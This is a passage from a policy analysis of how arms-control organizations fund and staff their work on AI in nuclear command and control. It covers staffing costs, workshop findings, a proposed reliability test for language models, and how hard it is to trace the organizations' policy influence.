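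A change in how the association reports benefits could explain much of the drop. In its 2024 return, salaries made up the whole total for pay and benefits. Siviq shows the same pattern for 2021, and Intellispect, a similar website, shows zeros for pensions, other benefits and payroll taxes in 2023. An employer of 13 people must pay payroll taxes, so the association presumably included these costs under salaries or somewhere else. Kimball's benefits were listed as zero for several years, then as $52,000 in 2025. The association may have started to report everyone's benefits separately.

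A rough calculation supports this. Kimball's benefits were worth 42 percent of his $125,000 salary. If the rest of the staff received benefits at the same rate, the association would have paid about $275,000 for all of them, plus about $50,000 in payroll taxes. Spending outside the two salary lines rose by $365,000 that year, so benefits and payroll taxes could account for most of the increase. If so, total staff costs fell by about 15 percent, which could happen if one or two people left.

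The explanation is still incomplete. The September 2025 list had about ten regular employees besides Kimball, and $535,000 would average about $53,000 each, which is low for experienced full-time professionals in Washington. Several of them may work part time, or some of their pay may be in another line. The association has reported pay inconsistently before. In 2021 it put only $5,180 in the line for Kimball's pay, and the line for other salaries was correspondingly high. The benefits and payroll tax lines in the full 2025 return should settle the question, and it would be premature to describe the change as layoffs without checking them.

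Even a full return would not show how much any of the three organizations spends on AI. The Arms Control Association reports its spending under broad headings. It spent $564,000 on "Research, Publications & Special Projects" in the year to June 2024, which probably includes its AI research along with work on Iran and nuclear testing. The employee count is also imprecise because it includes part-time workers and people who left during the year. Returns are published after a long delay. Carnegie's AI grant began after June 2025, so the first return covering it may not appear until 2027.

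### The cost of a technical researcher

Someone with machine-learning training could, for example, examine how a warning model behaves on old false alarms. If employing such a person cost $200,000 a year, including benefits, that would equal about 12 percent of the Arms Control Association's spending, 1.5 percent of Stimson's, and four-fifths of the yearly value of Pugwash's Carnegie grant.

A technical AI researcher would be an ordinary senior appointment at Stimson. In 2024 it paid five program directors between about $180,000 and $205,000 each, including benefits. Vestergaard cost it about $165,000 in 2021, before she left for a technology company. Stimson also had a surplus of $1.1 million in 2024, enough to fund the post for more than five years, although donors may have given much of that money for other purposes. It lost $2.1 million in 2019 and $1.5 million in 2020, so the surplus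 may not recur. Still, money is unlikely to be the main reason Stimson has no technical AI researcher, if it has none.

The new researcher would cost the association more than its executive director, whose pay and benefits came to about $177,000. Without new income, the hire would double the deficit to about $400,000, and the association would use up its net assets in a little over three years. An equal share of the Firebreaks grant would cover only about two-fifths of the cost, even if the association spent nothing on the rest of the project. The grant ends in 2027, so a candidate with other offers might not want a job that depended on it.

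Nuclear policy researchers cost less to hire. The Council on Foreign Relations offered a nuclear security fellow a stipend of $101,000 for 2026–27, without benefits, according to Opportunity Desk (2025). The Carnegie Endowment, which is separate from the Carnegie Corporation, advertised a similar fellowship for 2025–26 at $66,000 to $137,000, according to Idealist's *Stanton Nuclear Security Fellowship*. A $101,000 stipend would take about 6 percent of the association's spending. But neither fellowship is a technical AI job. AI companies compete for people who can test models and usually pay far more than think tanks do, so even $200,000 may be too low for an experienced candidate.

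The association could hire someone for one day a week, which at the same rate would cost $40,000 a year, or 2.4 percent of its spending. That person could check the technical claims in a report, but probably couldn't run experiments. The association could also train its current staff. Carnegie is giving the Institute for Security and Technology $400,000 to teach 25 to 30 nuclear policy professionals about AI, or $13,000 to $16,000 each. A course like this could teach Liang what to ask a supplier, but he would still have to fit the work around his other duties.

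## Whether borrowed expertise is enough

A technical AI researcher would be a serious expense for the Arms Control Association. Stimson could afford one but has mostly left AI to specialists in other fields. Whether either organization needs one depends on what the researcher would add. Two other Washington groups are useful comparisons, because one has AI policy staff and the other published an intern's post about AI.

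### The Federation of American Scientists

The Federation of American Scientists, founded in November 1945 by scientists who had built the first atomic bombs, is older than all three organizations and has staff working on both nuclear weapons and AI. Matt Korda and Eliana Johns work on its estimates of the world's nuclear arsenals, and Oliver Stephenson is its associate director for AI and emerging technology policy. Its *AI x Global Risk Nexus Project* lists six workshop reports, two of them about nuclear weapons, and a final report. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm, paid for the series and helped run it. Like Microsoft at Stimson, the institute had its own view of AI, though it was more worried about the dangers than Microsoft was.

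Thirty people from government, universities, think tanks and foundations attended the first nuclear workshop on 27 February 2025. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), they thought that US early warning already used AI, mainly the older rule-based kind, and that much of the rest of NC3 was too outdated to run anything newer. The government therefore still had time to decide where AI belonged. But the attendees knew of no process or metric for judging a proposal to add it, and Section 1638, the policy statement Congress had passed a few months earlier, did not provide one.

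The federation's most useful recommendation was to compare AI with other ways of getting the same result. Supporters of AI in early warning often say it would give the president more time. If a new program saved two minutes of analysis, giving up prompt retaliation would still gain far more time, with no new software. That change has serious drawbacks, but a government that looks only at software won't consider them.

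The second workshop, on 10 February 2026, drew more than 60 people, with contributions from Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, and Representative Don Bacon, a Republican. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that participants divided nuclear uses of AI into eight kinds, from weapons research to carrying out orders, and found that the risk varied greatly among them. Research might be fairly safe, while decision support could be extremely dangerous. Participants worried most consistently about speed, and one panelist defended slowness because messages that pass through diplomats and other people leave room for restraint.

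The federation found that testing was falling behind the development of new uses. Participants called AI models "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, so a high average score is a poor guide to performance on a particular task. The federation wanted separate tests for each nuclear use, covering false alarms, tampering, changes in a model's behavior over time, and how well people and software perform together. It also warned about "function creep". For example, analysts might use a program to sort satellite pictures, and planners might later use it to choose targets, although nobody had reviewed it for that purpose.

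The two reports differ on early warning. In 2025 the federation listed it among the "low-stakes" uses, which is strange because a false alarm could start a nuclear war. The federation presumably meant that the rule-based software was familiar. A year later, participants said that using AI to combine early-warning data might make an accidental error more likely. The new participants may be the reason for this improvement, but permanent staff make it easier to return to a subject and correct an earlier account.

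The federation had announced that the series would end with a global summit in spring 2026. The summit became a day of events in Washington on 20 May. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI & Global Risk Capitol Hill Forum* (2026) advertised four hours of panels, with speakers almost all from US organizations. More than 200 people attended a gala at the International Spy Museum that evening, according to the federation's *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026). The federation gave awards to two senators, an actor and the founder of Encode, the group that had lobbied for section 1638.

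The Federation of American Scientists' final report, *Converging Risks* (2026), uses a formula from national security planning in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. The formula suits attacks better than accidents. If a technician accidentally left a training recording connected to a live warning system, an analyst who scored the threat as zero because nobody intended harm would calculate a risk of zero. The report's policy advice is stronger. The federation put government capacity first, arguing that agencies need enough technical knowledge to evaluate claims about AI without relying entirely on the companies that sell it.

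The Federation of American Scientists has its own staff but still relied a good deal on outside experts. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment and Austin Long of MIT wrote the background papers for its 2026 workshop. Hays (2026) wrote *On the Precipice*, the federation's long study of NC3 modernization, as an outside author with money from the Carnegie Corporation. A fellow on a six-month, part-time program wrote *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, one of the federation's most specific proposals. The fellow named the offices that should write a testing framework and wanted two Pentagon technology bodies to join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates the Defense and Energy departments' work on the arsenal.

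Permanent staff leave too. Jon Wolfsthal was leading the workshop series in January 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2026), but by March the federation was calling him its former director of global risk. Yong-Bee Lim, who was already on the staff, took over the project and finished it. Stimson, by contrast, seems to have had nobody to continue its ledger work after Vestergaard left.

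### A summer intern's post

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation published its post on AI, *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, in July 2025. Higgins (2025) wrote it as a summer policy intern. He thought AI could improve early warning if people remained able to challenge it. He wanted leaders always to have an independent source for checking the AI's conclusions, and warning systems that would still work if the AI failed. A year later, the specialists at Pugwash's Rome workshop also asked for an independent assessment. This suggests that a capable newcomer could find the main policy points in published work.

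One of Higgins's suggestions needed review by someone more experienced. He proposed using several algorithms trained on different data, so that bad data would be less likely to mislead all of them. This would help if an enemy had tampered with one model's training examples. It would not have helped with the training tape in 1979, because every algorithm would have read the same false attack from it. Protecting against a false input like that requires a different sensor.

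The post is short and doesn't claim to be original research, so it would be unfair to judge it as such. Its main limitation is that internships end, and unless a colleague takes responsibility for the post, it will stay on the website unchanged while the technology develops.

### The case for borrowing

The hardest questions about AI in nuclear command are often about how nuclear command works. In the invented missile crisis, a satellite crew with its own display would have stopped the false warning. Someone who wants to require such a crew needs little knowledge of how to train a neural network, but has to know who confirms an attack, how long confirmation takes and what happens if the crew does not answer.

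An AI specialist would also have a great deal to learn. Participants in the federation's 2026 workshop said that developers often do not understand nuclear operations or crisis decisions, and Pugwash's workshop reached the same conclusion five months later. An engineer who joined the Arms Control Association might spend a year or more learning about nuclear weapons before writing anything useful, and much of the information would still be secret. Shanahan already knew military AI from the inside, and no small organization could expect to employ someone with his experience full time. For his article, the association mainly had to provide an editor's time and pay any fee.

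Partners can also fill some of the gap. The Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, which works with the association on Firebreaks, employs Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, according to the lab's *BRSL Weekly Brief*. The lab's founder, Andrew Reddie, is a nonresident fellow at two national laboratories that work on US nuclear weapons. He is also the senior adviser on AI at the Federation of American Scientists, according to the federation's *Senior Advisor, Artificial Intelligence*, so the federation and the association draw partly on the same person. Larger groups rely on outsiders too. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) took the risks and opportunities in its study of AI and other commercial technologies from interviews with experts.

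### What guests cannot do

A guest contributor is not there when the staff write the next speech. Shanahan had no duty to tell the association which parts of his article were out of date by the summer of 2026, and nobody at the association was responsible for asking him. Staff can easily miss outdated claims because the article looks as authoritative as it did when it was published.

An organization without technical staff also has trouble when its sources disagree, as Shanahan and Kimball seemed to in late 2025 about whether AI was already entering nuclear command. The federation's 2025 report suggests an explanation. It distinguishes rule-based programs, which the United States uses in early warning, from generative models, whose use the federation could not establish. If Shanahan meant only newer systems, both men could be right. A staff member who knew the difference could have cleared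 up the confusion quickly.

Staff who cannot follow a technical argument also have to choose guest experts by reputation, which doesn't help when two reputable experts disagree. For example, Peters thinks a model could usefully predict how China would respond to an attack, while Lin thinks nobody could check the prediction. An editor with no training in machine learning can see that Lin's argument is better, but would find it much harder to judge a dispute over whether a particular model's test results were sound.

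Hiring AI policy staff would not solve all of this. The federation's two nuclear reports record what experts said in discussion, and the federation did not present its findings as the results of tests on models. Someone who follows AI closely will usually notice when a claim may be out of date, but somebody has to run an experiment to find out whether it is still true.

### One claim and its evidence

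In his July 2026 speech, Kimball said today's language models are "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for work such as intelligence analysis in nuclear decisions. He attributed this view to "many experts", but his endnote cites one source, Shanahan's September 2025 article.

Most of the sentence is a quotation from that article, but Kimball left out one phrase without marking the gap. Shanahan had specified that he included "the more advanced frontier and reasoning models", meaning the strongest systems then available. Both men wrote "today's", but Shanahan was describing the models of 2025, and Kimball applied his words to those of July 2026. AI companies release new models every few months, so an audience in Italy could easily have taken a ten-month-old judgment for a current one.

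Shanahan offers little evidence for the sentence and cites no test. In the nearest endnote, he observes that the world has seen very few nuclear crises, so models can learn little from real experience about decisions to use nuclear weapons. This is a good reason to distrust a model that recommends a nuclear strike, but it has less bearing on intelligence analysis. Analysts summarize intercepted messages and compare reports of troop movements every day, so there are plenty of examples. Another endnote lists models that US agencies had approved for experiments, including ChatGPT, Claude Gov and Defense Llama. Shanahan does not report testing any of them, so the claim rests on his experienced judgment of the products of 2025.

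He may still be right. The participants who called models "spiky" in February 2026 were talking about newer systems. In May the federation wrote that the leading models could search and summarize large amounts of text and analyze technical material, but that their performance was uneven and depended on the context. These statements give his claim some support, but they too are general assessments, and neither describes a test of intelligence analysis for nuclear decisions.

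To check the claim on 2026 models, a tester would first have to decide what its three adjectives mean. The tester could then write 100 intelligence files about an imaginary country that is preparing its missiles for launch in some files and only holding an exercise in others. The advantage of invented files over historical ones is that the tester knows the right answer and the model cannot have read about the case during training.

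| Adjective | What it would mean here | A simple check |
|---|---|---|
| Brittle | The answer changes when something irrelevant changes | Reorder the paragraphs or reword the question and compare the answers |
| Skewed | The model's mistakes lean in one direction | Count false alarms and missed preparations, then give the country a Russian or Chinese name and count again |
| Opaque | Nobody can tell why the model gave its answer | Remove the fact that the model gave as its reason and see whether the answer changes |

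Human analysts would have to work through the same files as the model, since people also misread evidence and give reasons that did not determine their conclusions. Without this comparison, a tester could show that a model makes mistakes but not that it makes too many. The Berkeley lab could probably run this test on public models in a few weeks.

The results would be more useful for confirming the claim than for refuting it. If a model changed its answer in 15 of the 100 files because someone had reordered the paragraphs, that would be good evidence of brittleness. A perfect score would prove much less. If a model has an error rate *p* and each file is an independent trial, the chance of no mistakes in *n* files is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 100 files without a mistake, the true error rate could therefore still be as high as 3 percent. To show with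 95 percent confidence that it was below one in a thousand, the tester would need about 3,000 files without a mistake, and even then the result would hold only for files like those in the test.

Only a government could arrange the most realistic tests. In a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, the fellow recommends testing on data like what the military would use, some of it highly sensitive, with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and with testers who attack the system as an enemy would. Agencies also use special versions of commercial models, so an outsider's results for the public version might not apply to them. The outsider would also have to repeat the work whenever the supplier changed the model.

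Three web links in the footnotes to the introduction of Hays's study end with a tag that ChatGPT adds to links it gives its users, so somebody apparently used it to find or check those sources. This is common and usually harmless if a person then reads the source, but it resembles what worries Shanahan, that a model outside the command system could affect an assessment without anyone labeling its contribution.

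Kimball's main proposals do not depend on the claim. Even if language models became excellent analysts, a president would still want a second source for a missile warning, and warning software would still not need a direct connection to the launch system. But the claim could damage the association's credibility, because a Pentagon official with a good recent test could refute the sentence about brittleness and use the error to dismiss the rest of the speech. Kimball could have avoided this by saying that nobody had publicly shown language models to be reliable enough for such work. That version puts the burden of proof on those who want to use the models, and it would stay true until someone published the evidence. Making this change takes a careful editor more than an engineer, although an engineer on the staff would have been more likely to spot the problem.

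### Citation and influence

The endnotes to Kimball's speech cite US law, UN Resolution 80/23 and governments' promises to support his argument, but he does not say that the association's work helped produce any of them. If governments or AI companies had adopted the three organizations' ideas, the speech would be a natural place to mention it, because advocates usually publicize their successes.

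Shanahan's article, the Firebreaks project and the Rome workshop came too late to influence section 1638, which Congress passed in 2024, or the statement Biden and Xi made that November. Klare's articles were early enough to have had some effect. But a government commission had also asked for a declaration that only humans may authorize nuclear use, and three governments had promised most of this by 2022. An official who favored human control could have got the idea from any of these sources.

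Stimson has the clearest evidence that officials wanted its work, because Canada's foreign ministry commissioned Vestergaard's 2025 memo for a meeting of experts. This does not establish that anyone changed a policy because of the memo. Microsoft says it gets feedback from the Stimson fellowship, but it may not act on that feedback. Pugwash and the association got press attention from the Nobel laureates' assembly, which Diaz-Maurin covered for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists the day after it ended. Such attention may lead to influence later, but it is easy to overvalue because it is easy to count.

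The federation has better access to Congress, but its influence is also hard to trace. The lawmakers it invited to the May gala included Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator who had introduced a bill that would, among other things, ban the use of AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) praised the bill in its announcement but did not claim to have prompted it.

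Shared vocabulary can also be misleading. In March 2026 the federation offered a "menu of policy options" and told agencies to create "explicit firebreaks" against function creep. The Arms Control Association and its partners are also writing a menu of firebreaks, and Reddie is connected to both groups. The resemblance could easily be a coincidence rather than a sign that one group took the idea from the other. Nuclear strategists have used "firebreak" for decades, usually for the gap between conventional and nuclear war, while the federation means a barrier between a support tool and a more dangerous use.

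Stronger evidence would be an official text that adopted a distinctive proposal after one of the organizations had published it, ideally with an official naming the source. For example, if a future defense act required analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, as Shanahan proposed, his article would be a plausible source. A promise to keep a human in the loop would be weaker evidence, because it could have come from almost anywhere.

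So far there is little traceable uptake of the three organizations' AI work. A proper search of hearing transcripts, committee reports, UN working papers and company policies for their names and more unusual proposals might find more. It would probably still underestimate Pugwash's influence, because officials come to its meetings partly because they can take an idea home without saying where they heard it.
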